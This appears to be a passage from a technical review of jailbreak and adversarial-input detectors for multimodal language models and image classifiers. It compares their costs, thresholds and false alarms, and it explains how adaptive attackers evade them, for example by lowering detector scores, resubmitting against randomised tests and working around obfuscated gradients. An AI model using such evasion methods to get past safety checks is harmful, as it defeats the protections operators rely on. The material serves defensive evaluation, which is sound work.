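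Retuning JailGuard could help on LLaVA and InternVL3, where its AUROC was 0.78 and 0.76. It wouldn't be enough on Qwen2.5-VL, where the AUROC was 0.44, slightly worse than chance. Liang and colleagues also found JailGuard close to chance on Qwen2.5-VL using different inputs, so the problem probably isn't specific to one test set.

GradSafe, which compares gradient directions with those of known harmful requests, did badly for a different reason. Hua and colleagues used its original threshold of 0.25, which was chosen for a text-only model. It caught 97% of the harmful inputs on LLaVA and 85% on Qwen2.5-VL, but also flagged 65% and 45% of the harmless ones. Its AUROCs were 0.75 and 0.72, so a higher threshold would have raised fewer false alarms but missed more attacks.

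### Thresholds that don't transfer

In Hua and colleagues' results, JailGuard's false-positive rate depended heavily on the model, ranging from 22% to 52% across three models with the same inputs and thresholds.

*SALLIE* gives a clearer example of a threshold failing on one model, from its own activation-based detector. A threshold of 0.90 on images, chosen jointly for Phi-3.5 and another model, gave an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.50 on Phi-3.5. With the rest of the detector unchanged, lowering the threshold to 0.682 for Phi-3.5 alone raised the score to 0.99 with no false alarms. The higher threshold can't have caused any false alarms either, so an F1 of 0.50 means that the detector caught only about a third of the attacks at that setting.

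Changing the questions can raise the false alarm rate as much as changing the model. The *SALLIE* researchers chose settings that flagged at most 0.1% of harmless validation inputs, but on the test data their detector flagged 6% of harmless text with one model and 11% of harmless images with another. They applied the same 0.1% limit to KCD, a detector by Hua and colleagues that compares an input's activations with those of known harmless and harmful examples. Averaged over three training runs, KCD flagged 32% of harmless text on Phi-3.5 and 34% of harmless images on Gemma-3. Competitors ran this KCD test too, but this time they calibrated the threshold.

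Hua and colleagues studied why JailDAM, a detector trained only on harmless inputs, raises false alarms on unfamiliar data. JailDAM reconstructs the features of each input and flags the input if the reconstruction error is high. The average error was 0.099 for familiar harmless inputs and 0.158 for attacks, but 0.166 for harmless medical images unlike anything in the training data. When the test included such images and some text-only instructions, the AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.71.

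Precision fell from 95% to 57% in the same experiment, but part of that drop comes just from adding harmless inputs to the test. The AUROC is therefore better evidence that the detector performed poorly on the new inputs.

### Cost per input

The table lists the work each detector requires beyond producing the model's normal answer. The times come from different models and hardware, so only large differences are meaningful. A dash means there is no timing to compare.

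| Detector | Extra work per input | Needs the protected model's weights? | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailGuard | 8 answers | No | 13 s with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 47 s with LLaVA-1.5 |
| MirrorCheck | 1 caption, 1 generated image, and 2 encodings for each encoder used | No | – |
| CIDER | 350 denoising steps and 8 image encodings | No, uses LLaVA's public encoders | 1 s |
| TTP | 1 image encoding | Image encoder only | – |
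| VALD | 10 image encodings, then 10 captions and sometimes a merging step if the image fails | Image encoder only | 0.1 s, or 21 s if every stage runs |
| PIP | 1 run of the model, up to the first word | Yes | – |
| Gradient Cuff | 10 answers, or 110 if the first step passes the prompt | Access to token embeddings | 4 s |
| GradSafe | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | Yes | About 1 s |
| KCD | A comparison of activations from the model's normal forward pass | Yes | 0.03 s |

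A customer who can only send inputs to a commercial model could run JailGuard, MirrorCheck or CIDER. The other detectors need some access to the model's internals, though TTP and VALD can use a public copy of the model's image encoder if one exists.

The rarer attacks are, the more computation JailGuard uses for each one it catches. If 1 in 1,000 images is an attack, JailGuard generates 8,000 extra answers for every 1,000 images and catches an average of 0.88 attacks, or about one attack for every 9,000 extra answers.

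Asking a model directly whether an input is an attack might take less compute. In the *SALLIE* tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite caught 70% of attacks this way with a single call and raised no false alarms on the 1,060 harmless inputs. JailGuard made eight calls to the same model, caught 46% of attacks and flagged about 10% of harmless inputs. But the direct question isn't a full replacement for JailGuard, because it caught 25% of instructions injected through images, compared with JailGuard's 56%.

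### Using a weak alarm

If 1 image in 100 is an attack, an operator who blocked everything JailGuard flagged would turn away about 20 harmless images for each attack stopped. Such an alarm is more practical for choosing which inputs get a second check that uses more resources.

Suppose 100 of 100,000 images are attacks, and a second check catches 95% of the attacks it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless images.

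| Procedure | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailGuard alone | 88 | 20,646 | 0.4% |
| Second check alone | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| JailGuard, then second check | 84 | 206 | 29% |

Using both tests removes most of the false alarms but catches fewer attacks than the second test would alone. An attack that the first test misses never reaches the second, so the first threshold should be low enough to miss very few attacks, even if that means more false alarms. The operator also needs to measure the first test's recall separately for each kind of attack.

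The calculation assumes that the second check is as accurate on images JailGuard has flagged as on other images. This is unlikely if the second check also compares answers to altered copies, because a blurry CAPTCHA would probably fail both tests. A check that uses a different method, such as a human reviewer or a model asked directly about the input, is less likely to make the same mistakes as JailGuard.

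The first test also has to be cheap. If it costs c₁ per input and sends a share s of all inputs to a second check costing c₂, the average cost is c₁ + s·c₂. This is less than running the second check on everything only if

c₁ < (1 − s)·c₂

JailGuard generates eight answers per image and sends about 21% of images to a second check, so running it first saves work only if the second check takes more work per image than generating about ten answers. Human review probably does, but at 30 seconds per image, reviewing the 20,734 flagged images would take 173 hours. One call to another model takes far less computation than generating ten answers, so it would make more sense to run that first. VALD's cascade also starts with the step that needs the least computation.

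An operator can also respond to a flag without blocking the input, for example by answering the question but not letting the model send messages or change files. The operator could also act only when the same user triggers several alarms. If each image had an independent 20.7% chance of a false alarm, a harmless user would trigger six or more alarms in ten images less than 1% of the time. An attacker whose images JailGuard caught 88% of the time would do so more than 99% of the time. But real alarms aren't independent. Someone who regularly asks about blurry labels or small print could trigger one with almost every picture, so this rule would keep penalising the same harmless users.

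## What happens when the attacker knows the test?

Most of the detection rates so far come from static attacks, which ignore the detector's score. A 99% detection rate against such an attack means that 99% of the images from one search program scored above the threshold. It doesn't show that low-scoring attacks are rare, because the program wasn't designed to search for them.

An attacker who knows about the detector can make passing it a second goal. If s is the detector's score and τ its threshold, the attacker needs a perturbation δ that meets three conditions:

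- no entry of δ is larger than the budget ε
- the model's answer to x + δ is wrong
- s(x + δ) is below τ

Static attacks try to change the model's answer within a perturbation budget, but they don't try to evade the detector. At a budget of 8/255, each of the 150,528 values in a 224-by-224-pixel image can take up to 17 levels, which gives up to roughly 10^185,000 candidate images for a single photograph. A test set usually contains only one of them per photograph and attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that a defender has to show that no attack works, because one working attack is enough to defeat a defence.

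Keeping the detector's weights secret offers limited protection. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested attackers who knew the type of detector but not its weights. Against one detector for handwritten digits, attacks developed on the attackers' own substitute succeeded 98% of the time, the same rate as against an unprotected network under equivalent conditions.

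### The record on image classifiers

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and evaded all of them. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. One had seemed to work because of a quirk specific to MNIST, where clean digits have black borders and attacked ones usually don't.

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, evaded a two-squeezer version of feature squeezing on every image they tried, from samples of up to 100 per dataset. On CIFAR-10, the evasive images had an average disagreement score of 0.168, lower than the 0.225 for clean photographs. The team also combined three other detectors so that an image was rejected if any of the three flagged it. This raised the average perturbation length from 0.11 to 0.18, which is still too faint to notice. Combining detectors did not help more partly because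 images made to pass one detector often pass another, in 18% to 96% of cases depending on the pair.

Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, attacked the noise test of Roth and colleagues with images whose label scores imitated those of ordinary pictures. At a 5% false-positive rate, the test caught at most 2.2% of these images, so it flagged attacks less often than ordinary images. A new detector trained on these images caught 63% of them, but only 1.7% after a further attack aimed at that detector.

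In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences, including some detectors, and found every one substantially less robust than claimed. Neither Roth and colleagues' test nor Yu and colleagues' detector caught any of these attacks. Yu and colleagues' detector checks that an image is stable under noise and also close enough to a decision boundary. With that detector in place, the classifier's accuracy under attack was 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet.

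The last result matters most because Yu and colleagues had anticipated an attacker who makes images stable and had added the second check to catch this. They had also tried an adaptive attack, which the detector partly withstood. Nearly all of the thirteen defences came with an adaptive evaluation of some kind, so having been tested against adaptive attacks is little evidence of robustness until the reader knows how good the attacks were.

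### Can an attacker satisfy both checks at once?

Yu and colleagues combined the two checks because an attack that passes one tends to fail the other, so one of them should detect any attack.

Ordinary photographs have to pass both checks for the detector to be useful, so the checks can't contradict each other. If the attacker faces a conflict, it must come from also needing a wrong label within the perturbation budget.

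A linear model makes this concrete. If the margin changes at a constant rate, an image at distance D from the boundary changes its label under noise with probability Φ(−D/σ). The noise check then sets a minimum for D and the closeness check sets a maximum. Clean images mostly lie between the two, and the attacker has to reach the same band on the other side of the boundary. If the photograph starts at distance d and the minimum is D_min, the perturbation must have a length of at least

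d + D_min

The invented photograph used earlier lies 0.4 from its boundary. Suppose the noise has σ = 0.1 and the detector allows a 1% chance of a changed label. Then D_min is 0.23, so the attacker must move the image 0.4 + 0.23 = 0.63 in total. A budget of 8/255 on a 224-by-224-pixel image allows a move of about 12.2, some 19 times as far, so there is no conflict. If the attacker could move the image only 0.5, there would be a conflict. The image could get at most 0.1 past the boundary, where noise would change its label 16% of the time, and a better search method would not help.

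Often the apparent conflict reflects only the attacks that someone tried. Tramèr and colleagues show this by splitting Roth and colleagues' score into two parts. Let m(x) be how far the chosen label's score stands above some other label's. The test measures

m(x) − average of m(x + η)

where η is the noise. An attack that barely crosses the boundary fails because noise makes the second term small or negative. An attack that maximises confidence fails because the first term is abnormally large. Standard attacks do one or the other, which made it look as if every attack must fail. An image with ordinary confidence and ordinary stability passes, and nothing prevents an attacker from aiming for one.

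This also explains why, in Hosseini and colleagues' tests, an attack designed only to keep working under noise was still caught 49% to 88% of the time, depending on the noise strength. The attack had corrected the second term but left the first too large.

A search can also fail because the problem is badly posed. Yu and colleagues' adaptive attack combined four goals in one formula, and Tramèr and colleagues doubted from the start that one search could satisfy all four. In their own attack, Tramèr and colleagues searched more directly for the band between the two limits and found it.

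Yu and colleagues' detector estimates distance by counting the steps in a trial attack, but its code let the size of each step depend on the size of the gradient, so the count was a poor measure of distance. Tramèr and colleagues think the detector would probably have done better with steps of a standard size, but they don't say how much better. The linear example suggests that even a perfect measure of distance wouldn't be enough for the detector to withstand attacks at the usual budgets, though real networks aren't linear.

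A conflict is more plausible when the network has been trained on worst-case examples. One of the thirteen defences, Asymmetrical Adversarial Training, trains a separate detector for each label on images perturbed to fool it. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255 and a 5% false-positive rate, Tramèr and colleagues' attack cut its accuracy from 30% to 11% in one version and from 55% to 37% in another. More steps and restarts gained only about one further percentage point, so the defence did limit the attacker. Even so, 37% is below what ordinary adversarial training (training a classifier on attacked images with their correct labels) achieves without any detector.

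### What randomness adds

Many detectors choose their noise, crops or encoders at random, so that an attacker can't know which test will be run on an image. Of the ten detectors Carlini and Wagner tested, the hardest to evade ran each image 30 times with random parts of the network switched off, and flagged the image if its label probabilities varied too much. It caught 95% of static attacks on CIFAR-10. It still detected 60% of the images from their first adaptive attack, but a better-designed attack evaded it 98% of the time.

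To evade detection, the attacker needed a perturbation about five times as large on CIFAR-10, though it was still invisible. On MNIST, the perturbation came close to being noticeable. Carlini and Wagner called randomisation the most promising direction for future work.

Randomizing the test offers limited protection because an attacker doesn't need to predict the random choice. An image that passes under 95% of the possible choices will pass 95% of the time. The number of possible choices hardly matters. If an image passes under 50 fresh random choices in a row, the attacker can be 95% confident that it passes under at least 94% of all possible choices, whether there are a thousand or a trillion. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) also warns that an exponentially large space of random choices may not make an attack exponentially harder.

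ME-Net, another of the thirteen defences, drops random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. Tramèr and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 35% with an attack that did not properly account for the randomness, and to 15% with one that averaged over 40 random choices at each step. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) reports that adaptive attacks defeated all three randomised defences in its tests, including a randomised form of feature squeezing.

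Randomness can even help an attacker who can try again. Suppose a randomised detector catches a certain image 90% of the time. If the attacker submits the image 20 times, it gets through at least once with probability 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. A fixed detector that flagged it once would flag it every time. Tramèr and colleagues found a classifier so variable that it mislabelled unaltered pictures 5% to 10% of the time, which meant an attacker could succeed by resubmitting the same picture. An operator can limit repeated attempts by blocking users after several alarms.

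*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) argues that randomised defences don't get their robustness from randomness. Fixed versions of the defences it tested were no less robust.

Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) notes that it comes with a proven guarantee against perturbations up to a certain length. Adding more noise increases robustness but lowers accuracy. The guarantee comes from averaging over the noise, and that average is a fixed quantity, which the random draws are used to estimate. For a consistency test, this suggests that the choice and number of variants matter more than whether the attacker can predict them.

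### When an attack fails because it can't find the way

The strongest attacks follow a gradient. If a defence makes the gradient useless, such an attack can fail even though many adversarial images exist close to the original. Athalye and colleagues call this obfuscated gradients and describe three causes. An operation such as rounding colours has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the gradient carries no information. Random choices make the gradient different each time. A very long chain of computations can make it extremely small or extremely large.

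Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a 2018 conference whose developers claimed they withstood attackers with white-box access. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and attacks that worked around this defeated six of them completely and one partly. Most of the nine defences tried to classify attacked images correctly rather than detect them, but the lesson also applies to detectors, because an attacker still needs some way to tell which changes lower a detector's score.

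An attack can fail just because the network is confident. As explained earlier, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss contains the factor 1 − p, which is tiny when the network is sure of its answer. In Yu and colleagues' evaluation, an attack based on that loss succeeded 8.5% of the time at a budget of 0.1, while one based on the margin succeeded more than 32% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues, who usually see a difference of a few points between these two attacks, traced the larger gap to the attack code. It used the gradient at its raw size, so the attack barely changed the input when the network was confident.

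Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs of this kind of failure:

- an attack that takes one large step does better than one that takes many small steps
- a black-box attack does better than a white-box attack
- random guessing finds adversarial images where the gradient-based attack finds none
- a larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful
- an attack with no limit on the perturbation still sometimes fails

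The last sign is the easiest to check. With no limit on how much the image can change, the attacker could replace the dog with a real photograph of a cat, so any success rate below 100% means the attack is faulty.

k-Winners Take All, another of the thirteen defences, deliberately hides gradients by making the network's output jump after tiny changes to the input. Its best CIFAR-10 network had a reported accuracy of 50% under attack, but Tramèr and colleagues reduced that to 0.16% by estimating the slope over a wider area. A network like this would also make a gradient test unreliable, because the gradient at one point describes only the flat stretch before the next jump, so its size doesn't measure how sensitive the output is to a visible change.

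### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

The defeats above concern particular detectors. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves more generally that a very good detector would also solve the seemingly harder problem of labelling attacked images correctly.

A detector is robust at distance ε on a clean image x if it accepts x with the right label, and if it either gives the right label to or rejects every image within ε of x. One can use such a detector to build a classifier that never rejects an image. Given an image a, which may be an attacked copy of x, the classifier works as follows.

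1. Run the detector on a. If it accepts, return its label.
2. If it rejects, search all images within ε/2 of a for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

Now suppose the attacker moved the photograph by at most ε/2. The three images then lie like this:

clean x —— at most ε/2 —— attacked a —— at most ε/2 —— accepted b

The distance from x to b is at most ε. The detector accepted b, and within ε of x it accepts only images that it labels correctly, so b's label is right. The search always finds an image, because x itself is within ε/2 of a and the detector accepts it. The classifier therefore gives the right answer for every attack up to ε/2. If the detector is robust up to ε on 75% of photographs, the classifier is robust up to ε/2 on 75% of them.

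The idea comes from error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two errors, because it takes three to turn one valid message into the other. The receiver can correct only one error, by choosing the nearer valid message. Tramèr also proves the converse. A classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε, but the detector may reject clean images on which the classifier isn't robust.

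The classifier is unusable in practice because step 2 requires searching every image within ε/2. But the construction needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that data, not computing power, currently limits robust classifiers. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training already reaches 100% accuracy on attacked versions of its training images but is less accurate on new ones. If unlimited computing power when the classifier is run doesn't help much, then a claim to have built a detector that implies a slow classifier with record robustness deserves as much suspicion as a claim to have built a fast one.

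To apply the check, he turns published error rates into a minimum claim:

robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (false-positive rate + share of attacks missed + error rate on clean images)

One CIFAR-10 detector had rates of 20%, 19% and 5% for perturbations up to length 4, which implies a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The best classifier Tramèr knew of had 10% at length 2. Of the 14 detectors he compared this way, 12 implied a classifier better than any then known. The table shows four of the detectors described earlier in this section that were defeated or lost accuracy. Budgets are given as in the original tests, either as the length of the perturbation or as a limit on the change to each pixel value.

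| Detector | Dataset and budget ε | Accuracy implied at ε/2 | Best known classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, length 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| Asymmetrical Adversarial Training | CIFAR-10, length 1.7 | at least 90% | 66% |
| Yu and colleagues | ImageNet, 26/255 | at least 7% | 5% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |

Roth and colleagues' test is one of the two that pass the check, but its detection rate still fell to 0%. Passing the check is therefore no evidence that a detector works, though failing it is a reason for doubt. The check would also have given little reason to doubt Yu and colleagues' detector, where the gap is two points.

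The theorem covers only worst-case robustness. Most of the 14 papers reported results on fixed attacks, which Tramèr reads as estimates of the worst case. Claiming only that a detector catches 98% of fixed attacks doesn't conflict with the theorem. Rejecting a clean image counts as an error, so a detector can't look good by rejecting everything.

The distance must also be a true metric, meaning that the direct distance between two inputs is never longer than the distance through a third. The usual measure for an adversarial patch, a sticker-like region that the attacker can fill freely, breaks this rule, so the proof doesn't apply to patches. The right distance for a reworded jailbreak or an instruction printed across a picture is unclear. The theorem also assumes one correct label per input, while a generative model may have many correct answers.

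Detection remains possible within these limits. The theorem even allows it to be easier than classification, by a factor of two in perturbation size. Results for defences with mathematical proofs closely match this factor. One classifier provably labels 39% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under any perturbation up to 4/255, and a separate detector provably handles 37% at 8/255. These figures are far below the 90% or more that papers commonly report for detectors against static attacks, but a cleverer attacker cannot lower them without using larger perturbations.

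## How have the multimodal detectors fared against informed attackers?

JailGuard, MirrorCheck, Gradient Cuff and the response-profile detector were each tested by their own developers against an attacker who knew about the detector. Detection hardly changed in one test and fell to about the level of guessing in another. The attacks had very different aims, so the results can't be used to rank the detectors.

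### The share of attacks that work and pass

An operator mainly needs to know how often an attack both works and gets past the detector:

J = (attempts that achieve the attacker's aim and pass) / (all attempts)

Detection rates leave out whether the unflagged inputs achieved anything. The table shows three invented attacks with 100 attempts each.

| Attack | Flagged | Passed but failed | Passed and worked | Detection rate | J |
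|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0 | 20 | 80% | 20% |
| B | 80 | 18 | 2 | 80% | 2% |
| C | 50 | 45 | 5 | 50% | 5% |

A and B have the same detection rate, but A gets through ten times as often. C looks the hardest to detect but does a quarter as much damage as A.

Changes that lower the detector's score can also weaken the attack, so J isn't the attack's usual success rate multiplied by the detector's miss rate. In its static test, CIDER missed the same fifth of the adversarial pairs on both models, but J was 0% on LLaVA and 9% on MiniGPT-4.

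Overall accuracy is even less informative, because it also counts harmless inputs. If half of the inputs are adversarial, a detector with 90% accuracy could catch every attack but flag 20% of harmless inputs, or miss 20% of attacks and flag no harmless inputs.

### JailGuard: a test of one component

JailGuard's two targeted text alterations concentrate their edits on sentences with frequent words, because long jailbreaks tend to repeat themselves. Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows exactly how these sentences are selected and adds harmless text to draw the heavier edits away from the jailbreak. They tested this attack on 200 text prompts targeting GPT-3.5.

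| Alteration | Original prompts detected | Adapted prompts detected |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted replacement | 90.0% | 84.0% |
| Targeted insertion | 84.0% | 82.5% |
| Random replacement | 82.0% | 80.0% |
| Random insertion | 80.0% | 78.5% |

The test included no harmless prompts, so it measured recall but not the false-positive rate. Recall also fell by 1.5 to 2 points for the two random alterations, which don't select sentences. Misleading the sentence selection therefore accounts for about 4 points (eight prompts) of the drop for targeted replacement and none of the drop for targeted insertion.

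These results suggest that the selection step isn't a serious weakness. But the jailbreak inside each prompt stayed the same, so the test doesn't show how well JailGuard would detect a jailbreak designed to keep working after the edits. If each edited copy independently breaks the attack with probability α, the attack works on all eight with probability (1 − α)^8. That is 34% when α is 12.5%, 50% when α is about 8%, and 85% when α is 2%.

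The eight answers must also resemble one another, or JailGuard will flag the input even if the attack works every time. This is a real obstacle for an attacker who wants a long, free-form answer, but much less of one for a hijacking attack that aims at a short, fixed reply. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the attack makes a spam filter answer "Not spam", and eight identical replies would have a divergence of zero.

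Zhang and colleagues also don't report how many of the adapted prompts still worked. If the added text made the model refuse some of them, JailGuard's refusal rule would flag those prompts, so failed attacks would count as detections. They tested single alterations rather than the default mix.

The JailGuard paper did not test an adaptive image attack. Such an attack could probably beat a detector that used only one kind of alteration, as an attack designed to survive cropping beat the crops-only version of VALD. JailGuard's default mix of image alterations would be harder to beat, because the attack would have to survive whichever ones JailGuard drew.

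### MirrorCheck: a full-knowledge test on ten images

Fares and colleagues tested MirrorCheck, which compares an image with a picture regenerated from its caption, against a much better-informed attacker. The attacker knew the captioning model (UniDiffuser), the picture generator, all ten image encoders and the detection procedure. The attacker could change only the image, by up to 8 brightness steps per pixel value, and had 100 optimisation steps to make the model produce a chosen caption while keeping the regenerated picture similar to the attacked image. The attack averaged over the random noise in the generator and the encoders. It also used all ten encoders, since the attacker couldn't know which ones the detector would pick.

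Detection accuracy at the highest noise level rose from 71% with one encoder to 99% with ten. Accuracy at the two lower levels was close to 95% with three encoders, and it was above 98% at every level with seven or more. Fares and colleagues give no separate false-positive rate for this test.

The test used only ten pairs of image and target caption. Even if the detector had caught all ten attacks, the attack could still have a 26% success rate, since an attack that succeeds that often has about a 5% chance of failing all ten times. Fares and colleagues repeated the test with different random seeds, but this didn't add new images.

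MirrorCheck's high accuracy against the adaptive attack is suspicious. An attacker who knows the detector can always use an ordinary attack instead, so the best adaptive attack can't be easier to detect than a static one. Yet MirrorCheck's accuracy with seven or ten encoders was lower, at 91% to 92%, against a static transfer attack on the same model. Differences in images or thresholds could explain some of this gap, but the adaptive attack may also have been badly optimised.

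### Did the text approximation weaken the attack?

The most likely problem is the step from image to caption, because a caption consists of whole words and gradients can't pass through it. Fares and colleagues therefore used the real caption to compute the detector's score, but passed the gradient through an adapter. This small network converts UniDiffuser's internal representation of the image into the prompt representation used by the generator, Stable Diffusion.

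They trained the adapter on 34,000 pairs of representations from clean ImageNet photographs. To check it, they generated pictures from its outputs, and these matched the content of the original photographs. This is good evidence that the adapter's outputs are sensible for clean images, but an attack also needs accurate gradients, and the training fitted only the outputs. The attack also moves images away from the clean photographs the adapter was trained on.

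The generator could be another problem, because MirrorCheck normally takes 50 steps to generate each picture, and a computation that long may make the gradients useless. Running the attack with larger budgets, and with no limit, would help show whether this happened.

Fares and colleagues argue that the attacker's two goals conflict, because a very different caption produces a picture unlike the attacked image. But the encoders compare the new picture with the attacked image, not with the original photograph. If they also encode the attacked image as the target scene, the two will match, as they did in the static test where the detector and the attacker used the same encoder. Both goals then call for similar changes to the image.

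The attacker also chooses the target caption, so they can largely predict what the generator will draw without a gradient through the text. MirrorCheck's protection therefore comes mainly from the difficulty of fooling many encoders with one small perturbation. The detector averages the encoders' scores, so a mismatch in one encoder may not cause detection, although Fares and colleagues say it would. If four encoders give 0.7 and a fifth gives 0.3, the average is 0.62, which passes at a threshold of 0.6.

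### A second attack on MirrorCheck

Fares and colleagues also tried an attack with a different objective, which includes moving the image towards a picture generated from the target caption. The detector used one to five encoders, either fixed or with fresh noise added to their weights. The table shows the detector's accuracy.

| Encoders in the detector | Attacker knows all, fixed | Attacker knows all, with noise | Attacker knows all but two, fixed |
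|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 50% | – |
| 2 | 60% | 70% | 90% |
| 3 | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| 4 | 65% | 75% | 85% |
| 5 | 75% | 85% | 85% |

The 50% figure is no better than guessing if half of the test images were clean, and it means half of the adversarial images passed if all of them were adversarial. Using more encoders helped, as did keeping some of them secret. Every figure is a multiple of 5%, which suggests another very small sample.

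Fares and colleagues describe accuracy as still high when the attacker knows all the encoders, which is hard to reconcile with figures from 50% to 85%. These figures matter more to a defender than the 98% or 99% in the main test, because an attacker can choose the more effective attack.

Attackers gave up some control over the caption to evade the detector. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between the target caption and the model's caption was 0.73 for the static transfer attack and between 0.60 and 0.67 for the adaptive ones. Some of the images that passed the detector may therefore have received fairly accurate captions and done no harm, which would make J lower than the miss rate. The average doesn't show how many captions still contained what the attacker wanted, so J remains unknown.

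### Gradient Cuff: one clear failure in six tests

Hu and colleagues tested Gradient Cuff, which estimates a gradient norm from how much noise changes a model's refusal rate, against an attacker who knows how it works. They adapted three attacks to lower this norm: PAIR and TAP, in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request, and GCG, which adds an optimised string of characters. The attacker could change only the text, with no perturbation budget. The detector used the same 5% false-positive setting as in the static tests, where it wrongly refused about 2% of harmless prompts on Llama-2 and 3% on Vicuna.

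| Model | Attack | Refused, ordinary version | Refused, adaptive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | PAIR | 77.0% | 77.8% |
| Llama-2 | TAP | 95.0% | 89.8% |
| Llama-2 | GCG | 98.8% | 98.6% |
| Vicuna | PAIR | 69.4% | 35.6% |
| Vicuna | TAP | 57.0% | 56.2% |
| Vicuna | GCG | 89.2% | 88.0% |

Only the drop for PAIR on Vicuna is clearly larger than the statistical error. The other 64% of those prompts passed the detector and got an answer without a refusal phrase, which gives an upper limit for J. The true value is probably much lower, because GPT-4 judged many such answers in the static tests harmless.

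An attacker who knew these results would use adaptive PAIR on Vicuna and ordinary PAIR on Llama-2, where the ordinary version did slightly better.

The adaptive version of GCG made almost no difference on either model. Gradient Cuff may be hard to evade with an added string, or the optimisation may have failed. In principle, an attacker could both evade the detector and get an answer, since a prompt passes if the model answers it every time, with or without noise.

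The prompt doesn't need to be perfectly stable. Suppose the model never refuses the original prompt but refuses each noisy copy in one of ten answers. With Hu and colleagues' settings, the norm is then about 101, below the threshold of 131 measured for Vicuna. On Llama-2, where the threshold is 429, the model could refuse each noisy copy four times in ten and the prompt would still pass, with a norm of 405. Finding a jailbreak that works this reliably is difficult, especially on Llama-2, which refuses more often.

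All six results are for text-only models from 2023, so they don't show how well the method would withstand an adaptive image attack.

### The response-profile detector and GradSafe

Vashagh and Razavi-Far report an AUROC of 0.82 for a detector-aware attack on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.99 for static attacks. This could mean a large drop in recall. If the scores of clean and attacked images follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.82 corresponds to a recall of about 36% at a 5% false-positive rate. The same assumption correctly gives 93% and 74% for two versions of the detector under static attack, so it seems reasonable here, although an adaptive attack could change the shape of the curves. AUROC also doesn't measure whether the attacked images still fooled the model, so it can't be converted into J.

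This detector is easier to attack with gradients than MirrorCheck because it has no text-generation step. An attacker with the weights can compute gradients through nearly all of it.

Of the detector's 43 numbers, all but the two stability measures depend entirely on the embedding of the unaltered image. If an attacker could give a photograph of a dog the same embedding as an ordinary photograph of a cat, the model would label it a cat, and those 41 numbers would look normal for a clean image. A small perturbation may not be able to produce an exact match, but moving the embedding towards that of a real cat photograph helps the attacker both change the label and evade the detector.

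The existing UMK attack already evades GradSafe on LLaVA-1.6, so an informed attacker wouldn't need to design a new one. On Qwen2.5-VL, GradSafe easily detected UMK, so the attacker would need a different attack.

### How strong is the evidence?

The detection rates for TTP, VALD and CIDER come from static attacks. TTP would probably be the simplest to test against an informed attacker, because an attacker with the encoder's weights can compute gradients for both embeddings that TTP compares. CIDER is harder to test, because 350 denoising steps lie between the image and the score. A gradient-based attack could fail because of those steps alone, so a failed attack would be weak evidence that CIDER is robust.

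Independent testers have less reason than a detector's developers to stop at a weak attack. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 recent defences for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*, with attack success rates above 90% against most of them.

The table groups the detectors by the strength of the test. For comparison, it includes independent tests of three older detectors for image classifiers.

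| Kind of test | Detector | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Static attacks only | TTP, VALD, CIDER | No measure of performance against an informed attacker |
| Partial test by the developers | JailGuard | Recall fell by 1.5 to 6 points when the attack misled the choice of sentences |
| Detector-aware test by the developers | Response-profile detector | AUROC of 0.82 |
| Full-knowledge test by the developers | Gradient Cuff | Refused 36% to 99% of attacks |
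| Full-knowledge test by the developers | MirrorCheck | Accuracy of 50% to 99%, depending on the attack and the number of encoders |
| Independent adaptive test | Feature squeezing, Roth and colleagues' noise test, Yu and colleagues' detector | Attackers evaded all three almost every time |
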